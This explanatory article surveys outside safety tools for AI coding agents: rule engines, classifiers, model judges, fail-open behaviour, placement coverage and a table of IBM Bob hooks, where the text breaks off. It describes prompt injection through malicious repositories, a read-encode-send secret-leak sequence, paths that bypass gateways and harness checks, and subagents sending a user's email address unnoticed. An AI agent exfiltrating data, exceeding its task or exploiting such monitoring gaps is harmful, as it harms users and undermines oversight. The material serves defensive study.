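# Third-party and user-side safety tools for AI agents

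## What third-party and user-side agent safety tools are

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software, for example by running commands, editing files or sending requests. The companies that make agents build protections into them. Other companies, open-source projects and employers now add protections that work separately from the built-in ones. Some are free programs that one person installs on a laptop, and others are systems that monitor every agent in a company.

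Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder by deleting stale build output, sorting loose files into subfolders and updating the documentation. The agent's language model produces text and cannot touch a file directly, so it writes a tool call, a structured request for an action such as reading or deleting a file. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the request and returns the result. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, defines agents as hybrid systems for this reason, part conventional program and part AI model. In the survey's example, an agent updates a file by working out the steps, calling one tool to read the file, composing the new text and calling another tool to write it. Tidying a folder takes many such rounds. A flexible agent chooses each step based on what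 it has just read, rather than following an order that a programmer fixed in advance, as a conventional program does.

Most of these calls are harmless. But the agent may misjudge what counts as stale and delete the only copy of something, or a file in the folder may contain text that someone planted to steer it. Planting such text in material that an agent reads is called prompt injection. Project folders are a realistic place to find it. Anton-Aanei, in *AI Agents Targeted Through Malicious GitHub Repositories*, identified 22 malicious links on the code-sharing site GitHub in November 2026, leading to files designed to make coding agents run hidden malware. (Anton-Aanei works for the antivirus company Bitdefender, which sells a product against such attacks.)

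Several protections could stop a harmful call. The model may refuse to write it, because its maker trained it to distrust planted instructions, or the harness may require the user's permission before deleting anything. Both are developer safeguards, which the maker of the model or agent builds in through training, filters, permissions or monitoring. An outside tool is a safety tool from anyone else. One example is HOL Guard, an open-source tool published by a consortium called HOL. In HOL's mock session, which is much like the folder job, the tool lets the agent delete a build directory inside the project, blocks it from reading cloud credentials stored elsewhere on the machine, and holds a command that would rewrite the project's history until the user approves. A guardrail is any check that can allow, warn about, pause or block what an agent does, whoever made it.

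In this field, "tool" can mean either a safety tool or a function that an agent calls. As Kim and colleagues note, these functions may also come from third parties, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A third-party connector that lets an agent query a database, for example, is a tool in the second sense, and a safety tool may need to inspect it.

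### Who makes the tool, who controls it and who has a choice

The folder job involves a model developer, which trains the AI model, and an agent maker, which builds the harness and ships the product. Anthropic is both for its coding agent Claude Code, while the company behind the coding agent Cursor offers models from several developers. If there is an outside tool, its maker is involved too. The user is also involved, and often an employer who owns the computer and sets the rules. The job can also affect outsiders, such as customers whose records are in the folder or people who later run the code. They took no part in any decision about the agent or its protections, so economists call harm to them an externality.

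One company can hold several of these positions. Microsoft makes agents and also sells tools for guarding them (Fadilpašić, *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*, October 2026). Its products count as outside tools when they check another company's agents and as developer safeguards when they check Microsoft's own. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), the antivirus industry's testing body, uses a broader category. Its draft *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (June 2026) cover any product or feature that claims to protect agents, including controls that an agent platform supplies itself.

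"Third-party" describes who made a tool, and a "user-side" tool is an outside tool that the user or the user's employer chooses and controls. HOL Guard on a freelancer's laptop is both. Software firms use NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA, to add checks to the AI applications they build. It is third-party in those products but not user-side, because the person using the application did not choose it and usually cannot remove it. The user controls the permission settings inside a harness, but these are a developer safeguard because the agent's maker wrote them.

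Much the same safety tool may be controlled by an individual user or by an employer. HOL gives its guard away for use on one machine and also markets it to employers who want their developers' agents to stay within company policy. The paid team version has organisation-wide rules that cannot be weakened on individual computers. Other products are aimed at employers from the start. *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code*, from the security company CrowdStrike, describes a product that connects to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents, and compares each tool call with the organisation's policy before the agent runs it. Microsoft supplies the platform, CrowdStrike supplies the check and the employer sets the policy, so the employee who gives the agent its task may control none of them.

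Safety tools can also be opt-in, meaning someone must install them or turn them on; default, meaning they run until someone turns them off; or compulsory, meaning the user has no choice. Safeguards that a developer trains into a model are close to compulsory because they have no off switch. Third-party tools for consumers are mostly opt-in, even when they are part of a product the customer already has. Norton's security software includes an agent-protection feature called Safe AI. According to Norton's *FAQ*, Windows customers must add its Action Shield, which checks actions before they run, to each agent separately. Avast includes agent protection with its free and paid antivirus, but users must click to add it, so having the antivirus doesn't mean that anything is checking the agent. In a workplace, an employer that opts in to a tool can make it compulsory for staff.

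### The market in late 2026

No full register of these products exists. One public directory, the Agent Security Index, checks its listings against vendors' own sites. Its *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) listed 83 tools in six categories on 24 October. By 20 November the directory listed 102 in the same categories.

| Category | What the products do | Tools, 24 October | Tools, 20 November | Open-source share, 24 October |
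|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection firewalls and guardrails | Filter what goes into and comes out of a model | 16 | 17 | 31% |
| MCP gateways and scanners | Control which MCP tools an agent can reach, or check those tools for flaws | 14 | 17 | 79% |
| Runtime security and posture | Find a company's agents, watch them at work and enforce policy | 12 | 23 | 8% |
| Red teaming and evaluation | Attack models and agents on purpose to find weaknesses | 14 | 16 | 64% |
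| Identity and authorisation | Give agents their own limited credentials and permissions | 15 | 16 | 13% |
| Audit and observability | Record what agents did, step by step | 12 | 13 | 75% |

In October, 37 of the 83 tools (44.6%) were open source or had an open-source edition. Of these, 21 were purely open source and 16 also had a commercial offer. The November front page lists 42 open-source tools out of 102, or about 41%. Open-source code is common among MCP gateways and logging tools but rare among runtime security products, which enforce policy on agents across a whole company.

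These figures count only the tools listed in one directory, and the rise from 83 to 102 overstates how fast the market grew, because at least part of it comes from the directory adding tools that already existed. Eleven of the 19 additional tools are in runtime security. Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* now lists HOL Guard in that category as open source with a commercial offer. The October table had no tool with that combination in the category, although the press had covered HOL Guard in August. The list also has gaps. Agent Security Index's *AI agent runtime security platforms in 2026*, a 17 November comparison of 23 products, includes neither Norton's consumer tool nor Bitdefender's.

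Other entries inflate the total. LLM Guard, one of the listed firewalls, has had no maintainer since July 2026, and the code of another, Vigil, was last updated in January 2024. Of the 102 listings, 29 are red-teaming and audit products, which mainly find weaknesses or keep records rather than stop an action in progress. The total also depends on the directory's scope. Yuntona, a directory of security tools for generative AI in general, lists 147.

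Both large security companies and start-ups sell these tools. *The 10 Hottest AI Security Tools Of 2026* (Alspach, 2026), a year-end review for the trade magazine CRN, lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler alongside younger firms such as Noma Security. The year's products mainly showed companies where AI was in use, limited what agents could reach and intervened when an agent went wrong. Disclosures about "rogue" agents drew attention to the field, but Alspach found many businesses struggling with the more routine problem of seeing how their own employees were using AI.

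### Two tools for individual users

HOL Guard is the more independent of two examples aimed at individual users rather than security departments. In August, Pogorelec (2026, *HOL Guard*) described it as a free, open-source program that sits between an AI assistant and the computer and pauses risky actions until the user decides. It works with several coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, and runs without an internet connection. HOL says the program does not completely prevent prompt injection.

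The other example is AI Guardian, which the established antivirus company Bitdefender announced on 30 September 2026 (Bitdefender, 2026). *Bitdefender launches AI Guardian beta for Mac agents* (Sugue, 2026) describes it as a free public beta for macOS, available only in English, whose first version supports Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. The program runs in the background, compares each action the agent attempts with a policy on permitted tools, files and actions, and then allows, flags or blocks it. Bitdefender plans versions for other operating systems but has given no dates. Although the product comes from the company's consumer division, it is mainly for developers and other technical users.

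Bitdefender explained the need for AI Guardian by citing research in which attackers used altered tools to manipulate 20 leading agents. The attacks succeeded in 36.5% of attempts on average, and in 72.8% against one model. These figures don't measure how well AI Guardian works.

### Three older markets

Antivirus software, ad blockers and endpoint security are useful comparisons for agent safety tools. Independent companies sold antivirus software to protect computers running someone else's operating system, and some of the same companies now sell protection for agents. Users chose ad blockers for their own benefit, but these tools depend on access that browser makers control, and they affect websites that had no say. Endpoint security is the software organisations use to protect and monitor their computers, usually under central management. It is relevant because agents act through the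 operating system and reach files, credentials and networks, as CrowdStrike, which sells such software, points out.

### Substitutes and complements

Whether outside tools can replace developer safeguards, add to them or weaken them depends on how adding a tool changes total harm. Total harm includes harm to outsiders and any damage the tool itself does. H(D) is total harm with developer safeguards alone, H(T) is total harm with the outside tool alone, and H(D+T) is total harm with both.

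An outside tool is a complement to the existing safeguards if adding it reduces total harm, so that H(D+T) is lower than H(D). It is a substitute if it could replace them without increasing harm, so that H(T) is no higher than H(D). A very good tool could meet both conditions. Even a tool that stops some attacks can raise total harm above H(D) if it leads developers to invest less in safeguards or users to give the agent riskier work.

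Suppose agents attempt 1,000 equally harmful actions and developer safeguards stop 900. The safeguards' miss rate, the share of harmful actions they fail to stop, is 10%. An outside tool that stops 60 of the remaining 100 complements the safeguards, because only 40 actions get through both. If the same tool stops 600 of the original 1,000 when used alone, it is not a substitute for the safeguards, because 400 get through. And if users feel protected enough by the tool to give their agents three times as much work of the same kind, 120 harmful actions get through both, more than the 100 that got through without the tool.

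Opt-in use makes it much harder for these tools to replace developers' safeguards. Suppose a better tool could stop 950 of the 1,000 harmful actions by itself if everyone used it, but only a tenth of users install it, so it covers a tenth of the actions. If developers then dropped their safeguards, 905 harmful actions would succeed, 900 among users without the tool and 5 among users with it.

Product tests answer only part of this. Under AMTSO's draft, testers should first confirm that an attack can succeed with the product absent or switched off, and should record a refusal by the model separately from anything the product did. This isolates what the tool adds, which is the right measure for a tool that complements the developer's safeguards. It also leaves out attacks that those safeguards reliably stop, so a high score does not show that the tool could stop them on its own. A test with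 fixed tasks also cannot detect that users have started to take bigger risks. The starting point, H(D), is hard to establish from outside. AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which explain an academic survey of 30 agents from 2025, list which guardrails are in place as one of several questions with no clear public answer.

Toolmakers do not generally claim to replace all other protections. In its buyer's guide, HOL recommends several layers of protection, including the harness's own controls, and says that these and other kinds of product can be "complementary rather than substitutes". HOL is comparing types of product there, not measuring harm, and it assumes that the developer's layer stays in place.

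## How a tool checks an agent's action

An outside tool can inspect an action after the agent writes a tool call and before the harness carries it out. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes an open-source tool that does this, including its full decision procedure. AgentTrust gives each proposed action one of four verdicts. "Allow" lets the action run, "warn" lets it run but reports a concern, "block" stops it, and "review" holds it until a person or another set of rules decides. Yang built the tool mainly to catch both accidents, such as an agent turning a modest request into a destructive command, and the more common types of disguised command.

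### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the agent in the folder job proposes a command to delete old build output. AgentTrust handles it in seven steps:

1. It rewrites the command into plain equivalents, because one command can take many written forms. It only edits text and never runs any part of the command. Later checks cover every version, and the most severe result counts.
2. It searches the text for 42 patterns that suggest risk. They concern files, operating-system commands, network requests and credentials such as passwords and access keys.
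3. It applies 170 rules. Each rule specifies a kind of action, a text pattern, a risk level and a verdict. One rule blocks changes to system files, for example, and another warns when a command uses administrator rights. If several rules match, the strictest verdict wins. If no rule or pattern matches, the verdict is allow.
4. Unless the verdict is allow, it looks for a safer alternative to suggest, such as narrower file permissions.
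5. It compares the action with earlier ones in the session, looking for seven dangerous sequences. A match raises the risk level.
6. If the verdict is review, or is warn with no matching sequence, it can ask a language model for a second opinion. This step is off unless the user turns it on.
7. It returns the verdict with a risk level, a confidence score and a list of the rules that matched.

The rules need to be precise because a harmless command and a destructive one can differ by only a few characters. In Yang's test cases, one such pair is a command that deletes a project's folder of downloaded packages, which is harmless, and a command that deletes the whole disk, which should be blocked.

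AgentTrust combines its checks by taking the most severe result:

risk = max(risk from rules, risk from patterns, risk from sequences, risk from the model)

The tool treats the language model's verdict in the same way and keeps whichever verdict is stricter. The model can therefore turn a warning into a block, but it cannot clear a false alarm. The model never examines an action that matches no rule, because the tool allows such an action at step 3 and skips step 6. A dangerous command that no rule anticipates will therefore run unless the user has changed the default from allow to review. The confidence score partly reflects this weakness, since an allow with no matches scores 0.60 and a matched sequence scores 0.97. Each score is fixed for a kind of evidence, not estimated for the particular action.

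### A sequence that leaks a secret

Some harm is visible only when several actions are viewed together. In Yang's example, an agent reads a file of secrets, converts the contents to another text format and sends the result to an outside address. Developers do each of these things for ordinary reasons.

| Step | Proposed action | What the checks find | Verdict | Does it run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
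| 1 | Read the project's secrets file | A rule on secrets files matches, at medium risk | Warn | Yes |
| 2 | Convert the contents to another format | Low risk by itself | Allow | Yes |
| 3 | Send the result to an outside web address | Completes the sequence "read, encode, send" | Block | No |

The verdict at step 3 depends on the tool's record of steps 1 and 2. AgentTrust keeps a history of each session and looks for the stages of a known sequence in order, even if other actions come between them. It doesn't track the data itself, so it cannot confirm that the text leaving the machine is the secret the agent read earlier. A programmer who opened a settings file, encoded an image and then uploaded it could set off the same alert.

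Yang's account is inconsistent about whether AgentTrust blocks the upload. A diagram shows it blocking step 3, but in the published procedure a matched sequence raises the risk level without changing the verdict. Software that followed the procedure exactly could label the upload "critical" and still allow it. Yang's tests don't show which version is correct, because they present one action at a time and never trigger the sequence check. Anyone relying on the check would need to try it on the running software.

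### Rules, classifiers and model judges

AgentTrust's rules are predictable and take about two milliseconds per action. They run on the user's own machine, and AgentTrust identifies which rule matched. HOL Guard also relies heavily on rules, which cover 400 destructive operations on Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, according to HOL's notes on version 3.0. It analyses a command's structure instead of searching for words like "delete", and checks each part of a compound command, so it can catch a destructive part that follows a harmless one. But a rule can use only the information it is given. If a command uploads another program's output, the command's text doesn't show whether that output is a holiday photo or a customer database.

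A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories such as safe and unsafe. Classifiers trained on conversations can do badly on actions. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards on 1,220 tool calls, 352 of them unsafe, from AgentDojo, a test suite for prompt injection. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful conversation, caught 22% of the unsafe calls, and a similar model, Qwen3Guard, caught less than 2%. This is probably because a tool call can be unsafe without containing anything offensive, such as a call to send an email the user never asked for.

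Mou and colleagues trained a classifier, TS-Guard, on records of agents at work. It takes in the session so far and the proposed call, then checks whether the user's request is harmful, whether the action stems from planted instructions, and whether the call is safe to run. TS-Guard caught 89% of the unsafe calls and wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones, the latter figure calculated from the published results.

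A language-model judge is a general-purpose model instructed to assess an action. AgentTrust's judge assesses how much data the action could expose, what it could do to the system, whether it involves credentials, whether it goes beyond the task and whether it is reversible. A judge can take into account circumstances that no rule mentions, but it may be too cautious. In tests by Mou and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o caught all 352 unsafe calls but wrongly flagged about 62% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may do much better. But part of the problem is missing context, which a stronger model alone doesn't fix. Yang found that another judge, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, often flagged routine but unusual commands, such as copying files to a test server, because it had no information about what the project permitted.

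Judges are also slow and cost money to run. DeepSeek-V3 typically took more than a second per action in Yang's tests. A judge that checks the whole session must process more text as the session grows. AgentTrust reduces the text by sending only the new part of the session and a summary of the previous verdict. This cut the text by about 87% in simulated sessions of 50 steps. The simulation never called a model, so it doesn't show whether verdicts based on the shorter text are as good.

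Tools often combine these methods to limit the cost. *Prismor* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a free tool whose rules catch obvious prompt injections but struggle when an attacker rephrases them. An optional check settles clear cases quickly and sends only uncertain ones to a language model. The tool's maker reports that this check raised the catch rate by 30% on more than 800 test cases without flagging more harmless text.

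An agent can often continue its task after a safety tool stops one of its actions, whichever method the tool uses. Mou and colleagues returned TS-Guard's explanation to the agent so that it could look for a safer way to proceed, instead of ending the task. Harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average, and agents under prompt-injection attack completed about 10% more of their legitimate work.

### What a rule can guarantee

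*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes neural guardrails, which rely on an AI model's judgement, from symbolic guardrails, which enforce an exact condition in ordinary program code. A neural guardrail that catches 99% of dangerous actions still misses some, and nobody can predict which ones. Symbolic guardrails can do better for some requirements.

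Suppose an airline's agent must never cancel a flight that the customer has already taken. If the rule appears only in the agent's instructions, the agent may overlook it or an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore it. But if the cancellation function first checks whether the customer has flown, and blocks the cancellation if so, nothing an attacker tells the agent will change the result. A better model makes fewer mistakes but still makes some. On a customer-service benchmark that includes airline bookings, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a safety or security requirement from 52% to 20%.

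Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for agents in customer service, in-car voice assistance and medical records. They judged that symbolic guardrails could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Of those 93, 88 needed only simple measures:

- checking a call against stored data, for example that the person cancelling a ticket owns it
- rejecting any output that doesn't fit a fixed format
- asking the user for confirmation through ordinary code, so that the agent cannot skip the question
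- replying with prewritten text after a sensitive action

The other five needed more demanding methods. One method enforces an order of events, such as requiring the customer to log in before any other action. Another tracks where information goes, so that one passenger's details never reach an agent serving someone else. AgentTrust's sequence check is similar, but it only recognises a suspicious order of actions and does not follow the data.

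The remaining 33 requirements mostly called for judgement. Some concerned tone, such as staying neutral with patients. Others required the agent to avoid making things up, to collect information in a set order during a conversation, or to apply common sense. For example, an airline agent may offer compensation only if the customer "explicitly asks for it", and someone has to decide what counts as asking. The airline could make this rule exact enough to enforce by blocking compensation until the customer types the single word "compensation", but that would turn away customers who asked in other words.

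The 74% figure comes from agents with narrow jobs and few functions, and a language model wrote the medical requirements. Coding agents such as Claude Code can run almost any command, so nobody can list every acceptable action in advance. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 agent safety benchmarks, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents set exact rules that applied across tasks. An outside tool on a programmer's laptop can reliably stop specific commands, but it cannot guarantee that the agent won't cause harm another way. The airline's check is stronger because it uses the airline's own booking records, and the company that runs the booking system is usually best placed to write such a check.

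### When the checker itself fails

Like other software, checkers can crash, time out or lose their connections. A tool fails open if it then lets the action run, and fails closed if it stops the action. The failure may also go unnoticed. *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (2026) describes a check on changes to a software project. Git, the program that records such changes, ran a small script that started the checking program. In some sessions the checking program could not load a component it needed, but the script lost the error and reported success. The check worked in ordinary sessions, so it seemed to be working properly.

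Anthropic warns of a similar problem in its Claude Code documentation on hooks, the points where a harness lets other software inspect or stop an action. If a checking program crashes, times out or has a mistyped file path, Claude Code normally shows an error and continues with the action, subject to its own permission checks. A program that finds a problem can also fail to stop the action if it exits with code 1, the usual signal for failure. Claude Code blocks the action on exit code 2 and by default treats code 1 as a fault in the hook. Since version 2.1.295, users have been able to set a hook to block the action if the hook fails. The filter that determines when a hook runs may also parse a command incorrectly, so Anthropic recommends the built-in permission system for limits that must always hold.

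| Tool | What goes wrong | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust | An internal error, or no answer from the model judge | The action waits for review |
| A hook in Claude Code | The checking program crashes, times out or cannot start | The action goes on to Claude Code's own permission checks |
| Cisco's DefenseClaw | The checking service is unreachable or gives an unusable answer | The action runs, with a warning |
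| HOL Guard with the agents Grok, Kimi or ZCode | The hook crashes or times out | The action runs |
| HOL Guard with the agent Cline | HOL Guard is unavailable | The action stops |
| HOL Guard with OpenAI's Codex | The hooks are missing or turned off | HOL Guard refuses to launch the agent |

When a safety tool fails, it can block the agent's action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open), and the same product can do one with one agent and the other with another. HOL designed HOL Guard to fail closed when something goes wrong inside its decision process, but if the whole program is unreachable, the outcome depends on how it connects to the agent. A user who switches from Cline to Kimi keeps HOL Guard but loses the protection against actions going through while it is unreachable, possibly without noticing.

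Cisco's *Fail modes*, part of the DefenseClaw documentation, recommends failing open on laptops, arguing that stopping a developer's work every time the checking service restarts is worse than a brief gap in checking. It recommends failing closed in every case only for regulated systems that several customers share, where someone must get an alert as soon as the service goes down. This reasoning works best for accidents, since a rare mistake is unlikely to coincide with a short outage, and is weaker against an attacker who can cause the outage.

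### HOL Guard's settings

HOL Guard's users can also choose how readily it intervenes. HOL's package page for version 2 lists four settings, each of which interrupts everything that the less strict ones interrupt.

| Setting | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Gentle | Clear cases of exposed secrets or of data leaving the machine |
| Balanced (default) | Commands that send data out, prompt injections and risky code in software packages |
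| Strict | Weaker warning signs and untrusted prompts |
| Paranoid | Any action from an unfamiliar MCP server |

HOL's president, Michael Kantor, told Pogorelec that the default, Balanced, asks the user about access to secrets, destructive commands, suspected prompt injection, dangerous MCP calls, malicious add-ons and attempts to install something that keeps running. He said that outgoing network traffic and scripts in software packages only trigger a warning, and that Balanced blocks attempts to get around HOL Guard itself.

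Version 3.0 came out on 27 August, two days after Pogorelec's article, and has three settings, according to HOL. The default, Protected, stops data theft, mass deletion and attempts to bypass the tool. It also prompts the user about unfamiliar ordinary actions and remembers the answers. Extra careful also prompts the user when the agent contacts a new website or installs a new tool. Watch records actions without stopping any, so HOL recommends it only for tracking down false alarms.

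Prismor starts out much like Watch, with rules that only log actions until the user switches them, one by one, to blocking. New users therefore get a record of what the rules would have caught, rather than the immediate partial protection that HOL Guard provides. Prismor's maker also scores its preset configurations for coverage and for "friction", or how much they get in the way. Pogorelec reports that a preset for everyday development scores 31% for coverage and 9% for friction, while one that cuts off network access and operating-system commands scores 100% and 90%. These are the maker's own ratings, but they show why a default might leave many actions unchecked, since people may turn off a tool that interrupts them too often.

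### Scanning add-ons before installation

Some dangers are easier to spot before the agent acts. Agents install software packages and add-ons, including MCP servers and "skills", which are sets of instructions and code for particular tasks. A tool that checks only the installation command can miss a malicious package whose name closely resembles the name of a genuine one. Yang reports that AgentTrust misses such packages because it has no database of package names.

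Prismor scores a package's risk based on its age, the number of people who maintain it, whether it runs scripts during installation and whether it matches traces of known attacks. It blocks the installation if the score is 60 or more, or if the package matches a known attack.

HOL's plugin-scanner is mainly for publishers who want to check their add-ons before release. It looks for passwords left in the code, dangerous commands, insecure connections and settings that skip the user's approval. It also checks whether the add-on has a correct description file, a licence and a readme, and combines the results into a score out of 100. In the sample report on HOL's package page, an add-on scores 100, but half of the points come from its description file, and a malicious add-on could earn those points too. HOL's suggested setup partly addresses this by rejecting any add-on with a serious security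 finding, whatever its total score. Pogorelec notes that the scores don't guarantee safety.

A scan also covers only the version scanned. To catch later changes, HOL Guard records the add-ons on a machine and pauses when one is new or different.

### Reviewing logs afterwards

Other tools examine what an agent has already done. Excellent for Mac, a free app that came out in November 2026, reads the logs that Claude Code, Codex and similar agents leave on a computer. It looks for things the user may want to know about, such as an access key in a log file or a command that overwrites a project's shared history.

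Matt Waite, who founded the company behind the app, had such a problem on his own Mac. According to *Excellent for Mac spots AI coding agent risks on Macs* (Lagonsin, 2026), his agents sent his email address in more than 150 web requests between 22 October and 6 November 2026, mostly to museums and image archives. He traced the requests to 58 commands from Claude Code subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts for parts of a job. The subagents were working in the background on tasks that included a study of a brand. He discovered the requests by chance about two weeks after they began. This is Waite's own account, and his company sells a paid version of the app.

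A check before each action might well have missed the problem, because an email address seems less sensitive than a password and requests to museums are normal during research. The pattern was easier to see once someone searched two weeks of logs for one particular piece of information, but by then the address had been sent, and reviewing the logs could not undo that.

Logs have gaps too. Some record a command without its result, so a user who sees that an agent tried to overwrite a project's history must check the project to find out whether it succeeded. HOL keeps commands, file paths and package names out of HOL Guard's activity record to protect the user's privacy, so that record could not have shown Waite where his email address went. The agents' own logs could have shown him because they contained the full commands, but logs that detailed can also hold passwords and access keys in plain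 text.

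## What a tool can see, and who controls its access

Where a safety tool sits in the system determines which actions it can check. An agent often has several ways to do the same thing. In the folder job, it might update the documentation with the harness's own editing function or through an MCP server. A gateway, a program that routes the agent's traffic to its tools, could check the request to the MCP server, but even with better rules it could not check the harness's own edit, because that edit would never pass through the gateway.

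### Fifteen paths and eight designs

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) worked out how much each placement covers. They listed 15 kinds of path by which an agent's decision can take effect, and eight designs for placing a tool. The designs range from no tool to a check in the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to files, networks and hardware. For each combination, they determined whether the tool would check the action, the action would bypass the tool, or something else, such as a network filter, would prevent the action. The counts below leave out combinations where the answer depended on how a company had set up its system.

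| Design | Paths checked, of 15 | What the tool can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0 | Nothing |
| Basic gateway | 1 | The full content of requests that pass through it |
| Gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1, and the block prevents another | The same |
| Gateway that also carries calls to local tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3, and the block prevents another | The same |
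| The harness's own permissions | 5 | The function called, its inputs and the session so far |
| Harness permissions plus a basic gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | The inputs to the function |
| Kernel | 13 | File locations, network addresses and which process started which |

The kernel position might also cover a fourteenth path, depending on the tool. Five of the 15 paths bypass every design except the kernel one, so a company that combines several of the other designs still has no check on those five. Buying a second safety tool therefore may not close a gap left by the first. For example, adding a gateway to harness permissions gives the company more information about some calls but still leaves five paths unchecked.

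Each path counts once, whether it carries most of an agent's work or almost none, so these counts are not shares of an agent's actions. The list of paths may also be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues drew it up in discussion with two AI models, with each side proposing paths and reviewing the others' proposals.

### Coverage and meaning

A tool in the kernel covers the most paths but gets the least information about what an action means. When the agent in the folder job reads a settings file, a tool in the harness can see which function the agent called, which file it named and what happened earlier in the session. A kernel tool sees that a process opened the file and which other process started it. That record doesn't connect the file to the user's request, so the tool cannot easily distinguish a read that the job requires from one that a planted instruction caused. Its records also include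 activity from programs unrelated to the agent.

Tools also differ in when they act. Pogorelec points out that endpoint security tools that watch the kernel and file system act only after the agent has chosen what to do. A kernel tool may still stop the operation, but it has to evaluate it without information about the tool call that led to it.

A tool can avoid the trade-off by combining the two kinds of record. Toyoda and colleagues describe a research monitor called AgentSight, which intercepts an agent's traffic with its language model and matches it to events in the kernel. They recommend pairing a check in the harness with one in the kernel, because the harness covers the one path entirely beyond the kernel's reach and supplies context the kernel lacks.

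### Checking a tool's own account

A tool's log has no entry for an action that never reached the tool, so the log cannot show how much the tool misses. Toyoda and colleagues therefore built a program, also called guardscope, that compares the log with a separate record from the kernel.

Guardscope first analyses the tool's source code to predict which paths the tool can check. It then runs 15 fixed actions through a real harness. The actions come from a script, so no language model can vary them between runs. Before the measurement begins, the tool must refuse one action that its policy forbids, because a tool that was still starting up would appear to have gaps. A sensor in the kernel records what happens on the machine, and guardscope compares this record with the tool's own. Guardscope accepts the tool's report that it blocked an action only if the kernel record contains no trace of that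 action.

The results matched the predictions for the kinds of action tested. Harness permissions and a gateway together checked seven of the 15 actions, and the other eight took effect unchecked. The basic gateway produced the same counts with two independently written harnesses, Pi and OpenClaw, which suggests the placement mattered more than the choice of harness.

The one kernel tool in the tests, ActPlane, also checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and stopping one. A kernel tool could check many more, but only if its maker has attached it to the right hooks, and ActPlane lacked hooks for the other eight. Its seven were different from the seven that the harness and gateway had checked, so a machine with all three would probably have checked 14 of the 15, which supports the advice to combine layers.

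The evidence is still limited. The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the figures for the other 11 come from analysis of the designs. All the tests ran on Linux servers, and ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried. Guardscope also measures whether a tool checks an action, not whether the tool makes the right decision. A gateway with a badly written policy could check a request to delete a customer database and then allow it.

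Most products are placed where they have a narrower view. In the researchers' classification of existing systems, which relies mainly on documentation and source code, gateways are the largest group, and ActPlane is the only kernel-level control they found to test. Convenience may be part of the reason, since a gateway, unlike a kernel tool, doesn't have to run on the same machine as the agent.

### Agents on the user's machine and agents elsewhere

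Only someone who controls the machine where an agent acts can install a tool in that machine's kernel. On a personal laptop, that is normally the user, who can also route the agent's traffic through a gateway or attach a tool to the harness. A company that runs agents on its own cloud servers has many of the same options.

Agent Security Index advises buyers to choose a product based on where their agents run. For employees' laptops, it suggests products including HOL Guard and Zscaler AI Endpoint Security. For agents in a company's own cloud, its suggestions include Sysdig AI Defense, which finds agents using kernel records, and Rein Security, which runs a program alongside each agent.

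Neither group of products helps much if the agent's developer hosts the whole agent. The user describes a task in a browser or an app, but the harness runs on the developer's servers, where the user cannot install anything. Unless the developer provides a connection for outside tools, the user may have nowhere to attach one. The user can still limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do on systems the user controls. For example, a company can give an agent that works on its database an account that can read records but not delete them. Such restrictions do not cover what the agent does on the developer's servers.

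A Claude Code user, for example, can lose a check by moving a job to the cloud. Claude Code has the same hook events in the terminal, in code editors and in the desktop app, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. But cloud sessions do not read the settings file on the user's own computer, so a hook saved only in that file will not run there. If an organisation hosts the sessions itself, Claude Code also runs hooks that the organisation has installed on the host machine, so whoever operates that machine chooses the safety tool.

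Some hosted platforms provide a connection for third-party tools, as Microsoft's Copilot Studio does for CrowdStrike's product. Others run the check themselves. Toyoda and colleagues cite two Microsoft services: Foundry, which applies guardrails when an agent calls a tool and when the tool responds, and Agent 365, which sends calls to registered tool servers through Microsoft's own gateway. A customer may be able to set policy in such a service but relies on the provider's software to enforce it.

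A developer can also give customers records of what an agent did without letting them intervene. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) describes Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives organisations transcripts of Claude Code sessions. The service does not cover hooks and settings on employees' machines or activity by other companies' models. An employer using only this service could see that an agent had run a command but could not confirm that the employer's safety hook was in place at the time.

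### What only the developer can inspect or change

Even when the harness runs on a laptop, its language model often runs on the developer's servers. An outside tool can then inspect the text sent to the model and the tool calls it returns, but not the computation in between. The developer can examine that computation and can withhold some of the model's written reasoning. Subject to its privacy rules, the developer can also compare activity across its customers, and might notice the same planted text in thousands of unrelated projects, whereas a tool on one laptop would encounter it only once.

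Only the developer can retrain such a model. An outside tool can influence the model within a session, as Mou and colleagues did by returning TS-Guard's explanations to the agent, but the next session starts with the same model. If a model tends to delete files it should keep, an outside tool must catch each attempt, while the developer can try to make the attempts rarer. If a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can inspect or retrain it.

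The harness's maker has a different kind of control. It decides which events have hooks, what information each hook passes on and whether an outside program can stop the action. IBM's coding agent, Bob, gained hooks in August 2026. Eisele (2026), in *IBM Bob Lifecycle Hooks for Agentic Development*, reports that the first release covered five events:

| Event in IBM Bob | Can a hook stop the work? |
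|---|---|
| A session starts | Not listed as able to |
| The user submits a prompt | Yes |
| The agent is about to use a tool | Yes |
| The agent has just used a tool | No |
| The agent stops | No |

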